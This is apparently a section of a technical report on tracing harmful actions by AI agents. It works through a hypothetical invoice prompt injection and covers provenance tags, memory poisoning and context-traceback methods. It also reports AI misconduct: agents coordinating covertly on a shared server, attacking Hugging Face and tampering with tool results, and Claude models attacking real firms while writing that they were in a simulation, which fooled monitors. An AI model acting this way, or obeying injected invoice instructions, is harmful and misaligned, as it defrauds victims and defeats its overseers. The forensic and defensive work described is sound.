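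The company should therefore keep two tags for each argument. The narrow tag lists the probable source of the value, and the wide one lists everything in the prompt. An investigator can start with the narrow tag and turn to the wide one if it doesn't explain the payment.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses such links to build a graph of the calls that supplied each argument, then counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals behind each value. A count of two or more suggests that someone has passed an injection through intermediate steps. The count for Dana's account number would reach two if the graph included both R's reading of the PDF and P's reading of the summary.

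Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so the company needs a way to accept an external account number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner, Prudentia, that lets the user either endorse untrusted data or approve a single call. In PACT, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that raises the trust level for one role without removing the original sources. If Dana phoned the supplier on a known number, the tag might become:

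```
value     account ...7731
sources   PDF tag-310; phone check by Dana, 15:20
trust     user, for the payment account only
```

If the phone check later turned out to be wrong, the investigator could still find the PDF.

### Tags in long-term memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. R might store "The supplier's account is now ...7731", and P might use the note three weeks later, on a day when nobody has read any supplier mail. The note carries R's valid signature, so a signature check alone would accept it.

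Ouyang and Hou's system stores a signed record with each memory. It contains the writer, the time, hashes of the source and the prompt, a trust level and a list of parents, which are the items in the prompt when the agent wrote the note. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. A new memory c gets its level from its parents p:

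`trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with weight(p, c) > τ`

The threshold τ determines which parents count. If R summarises the note and later merges the summary with notes from trusted sources, the result takes the worst level among the parents that count. As with a long prompt, one note from the PDF would taint a page of reliable supplier facts. The company can avoid this by storing each fact as a separate entry with its own parents.

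The simplest setting gives every item in the prompt a weight of 1. A language model can instead judge each parent's contribution, which reduces needless tags but can cut real links. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge whose scores fall with every summary of a summary:

| Summary | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of its parent | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the warning remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. The fifth summary has no parent that counts, so the system labels it as trusted by default. A threshold of 0.1 would have kept the warning.

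The system also returns a low weight when its connection to the judge fails. Ouyang and Hou call this the safe choice, but their formula removes any parent whose weight is at or below the threshold. For payments, the company should treat a missing score as 1.

Ouyang and Hou first compared defences in a scripted test, with one fixed outcome per cell:

| Defence | Note from an unknown writer | Poisoned note accepted as the agent's own | Poison passed through a summary |
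|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

This confirms that the rules work as intended when the agent behaves as scripted. The tests with live models were small. In them, a summary of an external document went into memory, and a later session retrieved it. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did, though the confidence intervals allow rates of up to 16% and 28% respectively. A third model never took the action under any defence. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds.

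In another test, Ouyang and Hou mixed trusted and untrusted material in 13 cases that called for a sensitive action. Rejecting every prompt that contained untrusted material prevented all of the intended actions. Checking each parameter instead allowed nine of them to be completed and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values, partly by replacing them with values from trusted records.

The system can't trace a note to its source if nobody recorded that source. When an agent saved a note without naming its source, the default settings treated the note as trusted and the attack succeeded. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source. It stopped the attack but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had stored a direct reminder to send an email.

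Parents can go missing because of how the agent reads its memory. Some agents request a memory with a tool call, which the log records. In others, the framework adds memories to the prompt automatically. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) compared the two with GPT-4.1. All 80 successful attacks through a tool call left a record of the retrieval, but none of the 141 successful attacks through automatic insertion did. The company can fix this by having the framework log each insertion as a separate event.

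A record of the retrieval doesn't prove an attack either. Leong found the same pattern, a memory read followed by an outgoing message, in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. The investigator needs the memory's tag to see where its content came from.

### Signs that tags have failed

A tag can disappear without any attack. If R retypes an account number without its spaces, software that looks for exact matches will no longer trace it to the PDF. The loss shows up as an argument without a source or a memory without parents. *Agent-Sentry* treats values with unknown sources as hostile, which is a sensible default for payments.

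Matching can also return too many sources. If the number appears in both the email and the PDF, a text search will find both but can't show which copy R used.

Hostile text in a trusted source is harder to notice because the tag may be accurate. A company that trusted known senders would have tagged the fraudulent invoice sent to the Australian construction firm as trusted, because it came from the supplier's genuine address. Mail servers can authenticate the sender's domain, but not the person using the account. Fan and colleagues found that excessive trust in tool output was the most important remaining failure in their deployed tests. A company may discover this failure only after a harmful payment has gone through with tags that all look sound. It can reduce the risk by basing trust on who could have written the content rather than on which system delivered it.

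Excessive tagging is visible much earlier. Nearly every argument carries the same long list of sources, the harness stops many legitimate calls, and employees get used to approving them. The company can detect this by tracking the number of sources per argument and the share of stopped calls that employees approve.

Models may also ignore tags that the harness shows them. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on 450 tasks with five open-weight models. They added a statement that pointed to a wrong tool or value and labelled it either trusted or untrusted. Without the statement, the models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 12.2% when the label was "trusted" and to 9.5% when it was "untrusted", so the "untrusted" label reduced the statement's influence but did not eliminate it.

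All of these prompts included a policy stating which sources the model could rely on. Without the policy, the error rate for statements labelled untrusted was 14.9%. The benefit varied widely between models. The policy cut one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not clearly improve DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. Liao and colleagues built the tasks around conflicting information, so error rates in everyday use may be lower.

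Dana's company can show P the tags, but the harness has to enforce the rule on account numbers. If the harness logs each refusal, a rise in payment requests with external account numbers would indicate that P's model is ignoring the tags.

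## Reconstructing who did what after an incident

Eight days after the payment, the real supplier phones to ask why nobody has paid invoice INV-2217. Dana's company has identities, logs and tags, but an investigator has to assemble them into an account of what happened that the bank and an insurer would accept. The investigator should have no administrator rights over the logs, because an administrator may be a suspect.

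Li and colleagues divide an audit of an agent into four stages: find a starting point in the records, trace backward to its sources, trace forward to its effects, and check properties such as authorisation. They used this method to reconstruct attacks in four test scenarios. When others may dispute the result, the investigator also has to secure and verify the records before these stages and compare them with other parties' records afterwards.

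### Following the payment through the records

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The investigator suspends P and R without deleting anything. The investigator then copies the logs, payloads, saved prompts, agents' memories and published roots, and stores a hash of each copy. The bank, the mail provider and the firm that hosts P's model may delete old records on a schedule, so the investigator asks them the same day to keep theirs.
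2. **Verify integrity.** The investigator checks the copies against the root that the bank received on the evening of the payment. Entry E-9041 from the live database fails, while the copy in that night's backup passes. The live version says that Dana approved the new account number, and the backup doesn't. Somebody therefore changed the entry later, and the investigator works from the backup.
3. **Identify the harmful call.** A search for INV-2217 leads to E-9041, which shows that P paid 48,000 euros to the account ending in 7731 at 14:07:31. The proposed and executed calls match, so no software changed the account after P's model had chosen it.
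4. **Trace backward.** E-9041 contains token D-504. The authorisation server's log shows that P obtained it in exchange for A-501, which the server issued when Dana signed in, so P was using Dana's authority. The entry's inputs field leads to R's summary in E-9038. R's own entries show that it had opened the PDF, and tag-310 identifies the file and the email it came with.
5. **Trace forward.** The bank's reference, BK-55120, shows that the bank accepted the order. The investigator also searches for anything else derived from the PDF and finds that R saved a note with the new account number in long-term memory. Next month's payment could have gone to the same account.
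6. **Compare with the receivers' logs.** The payment tool and the bank each have one matching order, so the payment happened once and the log gives the right account. Neither has another order to that account. The mail server confirms when the email arrived and which address it came from.
7. **Mark the gaps.** The records don't show who wrote the email, who controls the account or who edited the database. The investigator lists these as open questions and notes who might hold the missing records.

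The identifiers connect the steps like this:

```
A-501  Dana signs in and authorises P
  B-502  P calls R
    C-503  R calls the mail tool      E-9037  opens PDF, tag-310
                                      E-9038  sends summary to P
                                      E-9039  saves note to memory
  D-504  P calls the payment tool     E-9041  pays ...7731
    9c41-0412  payment tool to bank   BK-55120  order accepted
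```

The indentation shows how authority passed, and the entries on the right show what the agents did with it. The path from the PDF to the payment crosses from one branch to the other through R's summary. This path shows how the number could have reached P, but proving that the PDF caused the payment requires a separate test.

Investigators need to describe gaps in the records carefully. Yun and colleagues distinguish an empty field, a missing field, and a record that the investigator never received. If E-9041 had an empty inputs field, the investigator could report that the harness recorded no inputs. If the field were missing, or if the company had withheld the entry, the investigator could say nothing about P's inputs.

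### Searching a log without a known identifier

Dana's investigator could start from an invoice number, but someone who only suspects that a safety rule failed somewhere has to search the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Flight Recorder's search on other queries besides the policy-check and delegation lookups described earlier. The table gives precision, the share of returned entries that are correct.

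| What the researchers looked for | Text search | Field lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check on a destructive command | 0.013 (1 of 79) | 1.0 |
| The delegation behind a destructive action | 0.077 (1 of 13) | 1.0 |
| The step that read the wrong environment's settings | 0.5 (1 of 2) | 1.0 |
| The chain of events that followed a poisoned document | 0 | 1.0 |

The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they ran each test only once. They concede that part of the gain comes from the search software.

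The difference in the first row is less dramatic than it looks, because one person could read 79 entries in an hour or so. In a log with a million entries, though, the same search might return thousands of matches. The last row matters more, even in a small log, because the plain entries contained no links to one another. An investigator who found the right ones would still have had to guess how they were connected.

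### Correct answers that the log doesn't support

An investigator can also guess correctly and mistake the guess for a finding. Sonnet did this in the October 2026 study of saved banking runs described earlier. For each of the 64 actions, Yun and colleagues asked their two language models three questions:

- Did a particular value, such as an account number, appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
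- Which of those records had the agent cited as the basis for its action?

Answering the third question often depended on the table that links labels such as `in-3` to records. The researchers supplied this table in only some conditions.

In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number in it and cited `in-3`. Without the table, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered that `in-3` was the bill. That was correct, but the evidence showed only that the bill contained the account number. With the table, Sonnet gave the same answer, and the evidence supported it.

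In the 28 cases that depended on the table, the two models did as follows:

| Reader | Table | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

With the table, Sonnet's evidence justified its answers in 49 of the 64 cases, up from 26. The number of answers that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed most of the improvement.

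Comparing the two models' answers wouldn't have helped much either. Without the table, both gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so an investigator who relied on their agreement would have counted those guesses as confirmed.

The researchers also wrote a simple program that matched text and looked up labels. It gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table, and declined to answer where it had to. Even with the table, the two models made 15 errors each. Dana's company could therefore let a language model suggest where to look, but it should check each link with ordinary code.

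The study covered 13 tasks in one simulated bank and had no human investigators. A person who already suspected the PDF might well make the same kind of guess, but the experiment doesn't show how often. The remedy for either kind of investigator is to record, next to each finding, the entries that support it and the version of the evidence used. In Dana's case, E-9041 gives the entry number and hash of R's summary, so the investigator doesn't have to guess which summary P received.

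### The agent that made the call and the agent that made the mistake

P made the payment, but that doesn't show which agent caused the failure. R passed on an account number from an outside file as fact, and P used it without checking it against the supplier register. The company's payment rules required checks of the invoice and the amount but not the account.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this question, Who&When. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. By that definition, R is responsible for the failure in Dana's case if P would have paid the registered account after an accurate summary.

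Their best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. They suggest that finding the agent is much easier than finding the step where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its actions, so a good score on Who&When would not show that a system could investigate Dana's payment from start to finish.

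The definition matters as much as the score. If the company asks which component was supposed to check account numbers, the answer may be the payment rules, and R may have followed its instructions exactly. Naming only one responsible agent would leave this out. The investigator should instead list every change that would probably have prevented the payment, with the log entries that show what each component received and did.

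### Matching OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how the comparison with receivers works when the agent's operator is unknown. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later, more detailed reconstruction by Hugging Face. It covers only the actions the company could recover, about 17,600 between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face recovered them from logs that the attackers had left on a code sandbox and matched them with logs from its own servers.

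OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies connected their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were examining files from an outside storage account that its agents had used. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company. Three matches then linked the cases:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack.
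- The hostname of OpenAI's internal package server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same outside storage account appeared there too.

All three of these together made a common source far more likely, though any one of them might have had another explanation. For instance, a thief could have copied the credentials from a public page, which is how the agents had found some of them.

OpenAI had useful records well before that. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack began in July with a new run of the same kind of evaluation, so better logging alone would not have prevented it.

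The package server had the same weakness as `svc-procurement`. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the server by design, so the credential could not show which agent had written a message.

### Counting the agents in the attack

To establish what individual agents had done, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to its transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the result of six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Its main findings rest on records of different quality:

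| Finding | Record behind it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board | Fits the 1,196 transcripts that a text search for the board's name returned | Agents also communicated in other places |
| They sent more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | OpenAI made the copy after agents had gained administrator access |
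| About 700 agents joined the attack | A language model's classification of about 1,300 transcripts | The model made errors, and "joining" included preparation, such as looking for exposed credentials |
| The attack began on 11 July, after preparations the day before | Times that METR estimated for individual actions | A few estimates may be hours out |

The figure of 700 is less certain than 1,200 because a simple search can establish whether a transcript mentions the board, but someone has to judge whether an agent took part in an attack.

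METR also tested whether it had the right transcripts. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. It found only three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. The first set evidently covered a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search.

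METR repeated the test on the larger collection and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had parts missing.

Dana's company could use the same test when it can't compare every call. It would draw 100 payments at random from the bank's records and look for each one in P's log. The sample has to come from the bank, since a sample from P's log could never reveal a missing entry.

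The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a web server's reply. METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The method works well in busy stretches of a transcript and poorly near the beginning and end, so it can't always show which of two agents acted first. A timestamp on every entry would have avoided the problem.

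At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, also contained tool results that agents had tampered with. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering. For the attack itself, Hugging Face's server logs provide a check on the agents' transcripts.

The agents were also hard to identify because they had chosen their own names on the board. METR at first took one agent's name, PHASEONE, for a stage of a project. This agent was an important coordinator. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine contained assignments that led back to it, sometimes through other agents. These assignments were only messages, so a delegation chain built from tokens would not have included them. METR had to work out from the text who had directed whom.

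The transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access, and most of the analysis came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and described a plainly deceptive action as fairly harmless. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

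OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The counts therefore leave out the agents that broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

### Looking for incidents that nobody noticed

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but Anthropic had to find out whether its models had broken into outside systems without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents.

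In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a further set of runs with internet access that the review's AI-assisted search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's September assessment describes the wider search that followed. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

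That is good evidence that few such incidents remain undiscovered in those transcripts, but it's weaker than the number 481 million makes it seem. The search found four known cases again, which doesn't show how many unknown ones it would miss. A better test would have been to plant realistic incidents in the data and count how many the search found.

Establishing who acted was easy in these four incidents because each of the seven runs involved a single copy of Claude, with no delegation to trace. Explaining why the models attacked real companies was harder. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they often repeated this in their reasoning. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

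In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The explanation also didn't fit Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

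The written reasoning could also mislead an AI investigator. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. If P's reasoning contains a statement that the account was genuine, Dana's investigator should therefore report that P "wrote" this, not that P "believed" it.

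## Finding the input that caused a harmful action

Dana's investigator has a path from the PDF to the payment. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call this kind of connection a candidate link, meaning a possible but unconfirmed contribution. The bank and the insurer will want to know whether P would have paid the same account without the PDF.

The tags rule out every document that R never read, but they may still leave many possible sources. Suppose R's prompt contained 12 emails and attachments, all tagged "external", when R wrote the summary. The summary inherits all 12 sources, and a text search for the account number might match several of them.

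### Replaying the payment without the PDF

The investigator can measure the effect of an item by running the task again with and without it:

`effect(i) = P(action | all items) − P(action | all items except i)`

Here P(...) is the probability of the action, which the investigator estimates by counting how often it recurs. For Dana's payment, the test goes like this:

1. Restore the saved prompts, model settings and memory as they were just before R read the mail. The memory matters because R later saved a note with the fraudster's account number, and a replay that could read this note would be contaminated.
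2. Replace the payment tool with a stand-in that records each order and returns a plausible reply. Otherwise every replay could send another 48,000 euros.
3. Run the task 20 times with all 12 items, and count the payments to the account ending in 7731.
4. Run it 20 more times without the PDF.

The replay has to start with R. If it started with P and reused R's old summary, removing the PDF would change nothing.

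Suppose the payment recurs in 17 of the first 20 runs and in 1 of the second 20. The effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.9, but even the low end is a large effect. If the PDF never prevents a payment, about 16 of the 17 payments (94%) would not have happened without it.

The investigator also examines the one payment made without the PDF, since a model is very unlikely to guess an account number. She finds that R took the number from an older message in which the fraudster had mentioned it.

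The test can identify an input as a cause even when nothing is wrong with that input. For example, removing Dana's request would stop the payment in every run, although the request was not at fault. The investigator should therefore keep the request and the standing instructions fixed and test only the suspect items. Replacing an item is better than deleting it, because an email that refers to a missing attachment could itself change what R does. Replacing the invoice with a copy that lacks the new bank details would show whether those details, rather than the rest of the PDF, caused the payment.

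Testing all 12 items one by one takes 260 runs, 20 for each item plus 20 for the baseline. If there is only one cause, halving the set takes fewer runs. The investigator removes six items and runs the task 20 times. If the payments stop, the cause is among those six; otherwise, it is among the other six. Repeating this with the remaining items finds the cause in at most four rounds in total, or about 100 runs including the baseline.

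### Two copies, or two halves of one instruction

Now suppose the covering email repeated the PDF's instruction in full. Removing the PDF leaves the copy in the email, and removing the email leaves the PDF, so each item appears to have no effect. The opposite happens if the fraudster put half of the instruction in each. The table assumes that the other ten items are present throughout:

| Suspect items present | Payments with two full copies | Payments with two halves |
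|---|---|---|
| Email and PDF | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| PDF only | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Email only | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

If two inputs each contain a copy of the harmful instruction, removing one input at a time misses both, because the agent still acts on the remaining copy. Adding one input at a time finds them, since either copy is enough to cause the action. If the instruction is instead split between two inputs, removing either half prevents the action, so removal finds both. Adding one input at a time misses them because the agent needs both halves to act.

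The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both cases. It averages the effect of adding an item over every order in which the items could be added. With two copies, the PDF has an effect of 0.80 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. With two halves, these effects are reversed. The average is 0.40 in both cases, so the score identifies both items as causes but doesn't show whether they were copies or halves. An exact calculation also requires many runs. Twelve items have 4,096 possible combinations, so testing each combination 20 times would take 81,920 runs.

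Copies can mislead the halving search too. If the email and the PDF fall into different halves, the payments continue whichever half the investigator removes, and the search may identify a harmless message as the cause. A final 20 runs without that message would expose the mistake, because the payments would continue.

### When the original conditions are gone

Replaying a run with an input removed is informative only if the unchanged run still produces the harmful action when replayed. Yun and colleagues ran into this problem with their simulated banking agents. Of 694 completed runs, 23 contained an action that broke the authorisation rules, and only three of those had a recorded link from the first such action to a qualifying earlier input. In the one case where they tried removing the input, the incident did not recur in two replays without it, but it did not recur in two unchanged replays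 either. They reported the effect as unidentified rather than zero, because there was no incident for the removal to prevent.

If the provider has retired the model version that P used, the investigator can test only its successor. Suppose the successor pays the fraudster in 2 of 20 runs with the PDF and in none without it. This is weak evidence about the old model, which may have been much easier to mislead. A large effect on the new model would show that the PDF can cause such a payment, but not that it caused this one. Dana's company could ask its provider to keep old versions available for a fixed period, or use a model whose weights it can store.

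Changes in the outside world can also distort a rerun. The harness can return the recorded result for any tool call that P made the first time, but without the PDF, P might make a new call, such as looking up the account in the supplier register. Eight days later, the register may contain a fraud warning that wasn't there originally. The investigator should use a backup of the register from the day of the payment and mark any run that needed information nobody had saved.

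### Ranking the texts in a long prompt

Testing each text in a prompt that contains 200 of them would take 4,020 runs. Methods called context traceback need less computation. They rank the texts by how much each one probably contributed to an output.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the model its original output and calculates how probable that output would have been with some of the texts missing, without generating new outputs. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits these in half, scores the halves and again keeps the best five, until five single texts remain. To score a group, it uses the removal test, the test of each text alone and an estimate of the Shapley value, and takes the highest result because each works in different cases.

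To compare methods, they planted the same malicious instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 words, which they divided into passages of 100 words. Each method had to name five passages. The last row comes from a later paper that used the same set-up. Besides precision, the table gives recall, which is the share of malicious passages that the method named:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per trace |
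|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which passages it used | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Shapley estimate, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Removing one passage at a time fails here for the same reason as with the two copies of Dana's instruction. Each copy was enough to mislead the model by itself, so testing each passage alone works as well as TracLLM, and it takes a hundredth of the time. TracLLM does better when two texts mislead the model only in combination. In a test of that case, it found 95% of the malicious texts, while testing each passage alone found 14%.

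Asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, to cite its sources worked better, but an attacker can interfere with the citations. On one set of questions with false documents among the sources, the method's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when each false document contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage."

Wang and colleagues also prove that their method finds every responsible text if it is allowed to name at least that many texts and either all of them are necessary for the output or any one of them is enough. They argue from this that an attacker would struggle to evade the method, but they didn't test an attack designed to evade it. If there are more malicious texts than the method can name, the investigator can remove the first five it names and repeat the search until the output changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 rounds on average and reduced the attack's success rate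 from 79% to 1%.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which the model computes as it writes and which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It scores a text by the average weight of its five most heavily weighted tokens, because most of the others add only noise. If several texts contain copies of the same instruction, the model's attention is split among them, which lowers the score of each. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, and averages the scores, so that the copies appear together less often.

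The AttnTrace paper also tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked and optimised a malicious text to produce the wrong answer while attracting as little attention as possible. Attacks that pursued both goals misled the model in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace identified the malicious text every time the attack succeeded. This is encouraging, though the test used one small model and a single malicious text at the end of the prompt. When an instruction was split into four scattered pieces, AttnTrace found between 77% and 87% of the pieces by naming five passages. Naming ten raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the named passages were then harmless.

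Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal attention weights, so Wang and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the closed model's prompt and output. For GPT-5, the small model identified 92% of the malicious passages. When they removed the five passages it identified, the attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero. The second result is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model that was attacked.

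One example in the AttnTrace paper closely resembles Dana's case. An academic paper contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and GPT-4o-mini recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first.

The investigator would have to trace Dana's payment twice, once from the account number in P's order to R's summary, and once from the number in the summary to the PDF. If each trace were right 95% of the time, both would be right about 90% of the time. The investigator should therefore use the ranking to choose which texts to test by replay. Such a test takes 40 runs, 20 with all the texts and 20 without the five highest-ranked, even if the prompt contains 200 texts.

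### Searching a poisoned document store

Many agents search a large store of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a fraudster has planted 20 false invoices in the store, the prompt may contain only five, and if those were deleted from the store, the next search would add another five.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address this with a system called RAGForensics. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

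1. It retrieves the texts that best match the question, using the same search as the agent.
2. It asks a language model whether each text would lead to the wrong answer. The model has to ignore its own knowledge of whether the text is true.
3. It removes the texts that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found as many harmless texts as the agent normally retrieves.

The system doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's model or search engine. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three datasets with three kinds of poisoning, and they report that it also withstood two attacks designed to evade it. They note that a wrong answer may come from something false the model learned in training rather than from poisoning. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that there is a poisoned text to find.

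RAGForensics judges each text separately, so, like testing one passage at a time, it can miss an instruction split among several texts. In the AttnTrace experiments, RAGForensics and its successor RAGOrigin did about as well as AttnTrace on ordinary attacks but poorly on split instructions. For a large store, the investigator can first use RAGForensics to remove texts that are malicious on their own, then run AttnTrace on the prompt that caused the incident to look for pieces of a split instruction.

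### Following influence through a whole run

Context traceback explains one output from one prompt. *Ghost in the Agent* describes NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's complete log after the run. It builds a graph of how content moved through prompts, tools and memory, and it keeps the links when one session saves a note and another reads it. When the graph reaches a sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks for two kinds of influence:

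- It compares the action's arguments with earlier sources by wording and by meaning. This can connect a paraphrased patient record in a report to the web page that told the agent to include it.
- If it finds no such match, it asks whether the agent would still have acted without the source. In one example, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its findings to an outside server instead of running code. The choice of tool is the evidence here, since an argument need not repeat anything from the source.

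The second check approximates the replay test but takes less compute. It asks a language model to judge what would have happened, in a query averaging 457 tokens, instead of running the whole agent again. That judgement can be wrong in ways that 20 replays would reveal.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Its precision was 0.921 and its recall 0.935. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The audit took about a quarter of a second per step. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its designers built the benchmark around kinds of influence that FIDES doesn't try to track. They also left out some attacks, including manipulated images and text disguised with lookalike characters. NeuroTaint is useful for finding inputs that may have caused a harmful action in a long run, but the investigator should still confirm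 important findings by replay.

### What memory logs can trace

R's note could have caused a wrong payment weeks later, when the PDF was no longer in any prompt. Leong's June 2026 paper measures how often logs of tool calls would allow someone to trace such an attack. In the attacks it studies, the agent's memory contains a false rule about where to send information, and the agent follows it in a later session. The traceable share depended almost entirely on whether the agent's use of memory appeared in the log:

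| How the memory worked | Successful attacks that left a memory record |
|---|---|
| The agent read the rule through a logged tool call | 289 of 289 left a retrieval |
| Software put the rule in the prompt, but the agent saved notes through logged calls | 24 of 28 left a save |
| Software handled both without logged calls | 0 of 53 |

The result in the first row is close to a logical necessity, because an agent that can get the attacker's address only through a logged call has to make that call before it sends the email. The 289 attacks covered four models, two ways of searching memory and two ways of sending information out. But they came from only 87 distinct set-ups, and repeated runs of one set-up usually behave alike. No single planned group of tests had enough set-ups to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

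The 28 attacks in the second row are those with no logged retrieval. Leong later repeated the test and logged what the agent saved. In all 37 attacks in which a save preceded the email, the agent had saved the attacker's text. In the third row, the worst for an investigator, a better detector couldn't help unless the framework logged its own memory operations. OpenTelemetry already defines separate records for these operations.

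A logged retrieval shows that the agent read something from memory before it sent an email, but not that it used what it read. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the rule was already in the prompt, the agent first retrieved stored facts that were, with few exceptions, unrelated to the attacker. An investigator needs the identifier or hash of the entry that each retrieval returned and the arguments of the action that followed.

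The absence of a retrieval is more informative. In a follow-up experiment, Leong put the rule in the prompt every time and varied only whether memory also contained it. The model retrieved the rule in 108 of 108 trials when memory contained it and in 0 of 108 when it didn't. So if P had paid the fraudster in a later session without reading memory through a tool, the investigator should look for the number in P's prompt, including any notes the framework inserted.

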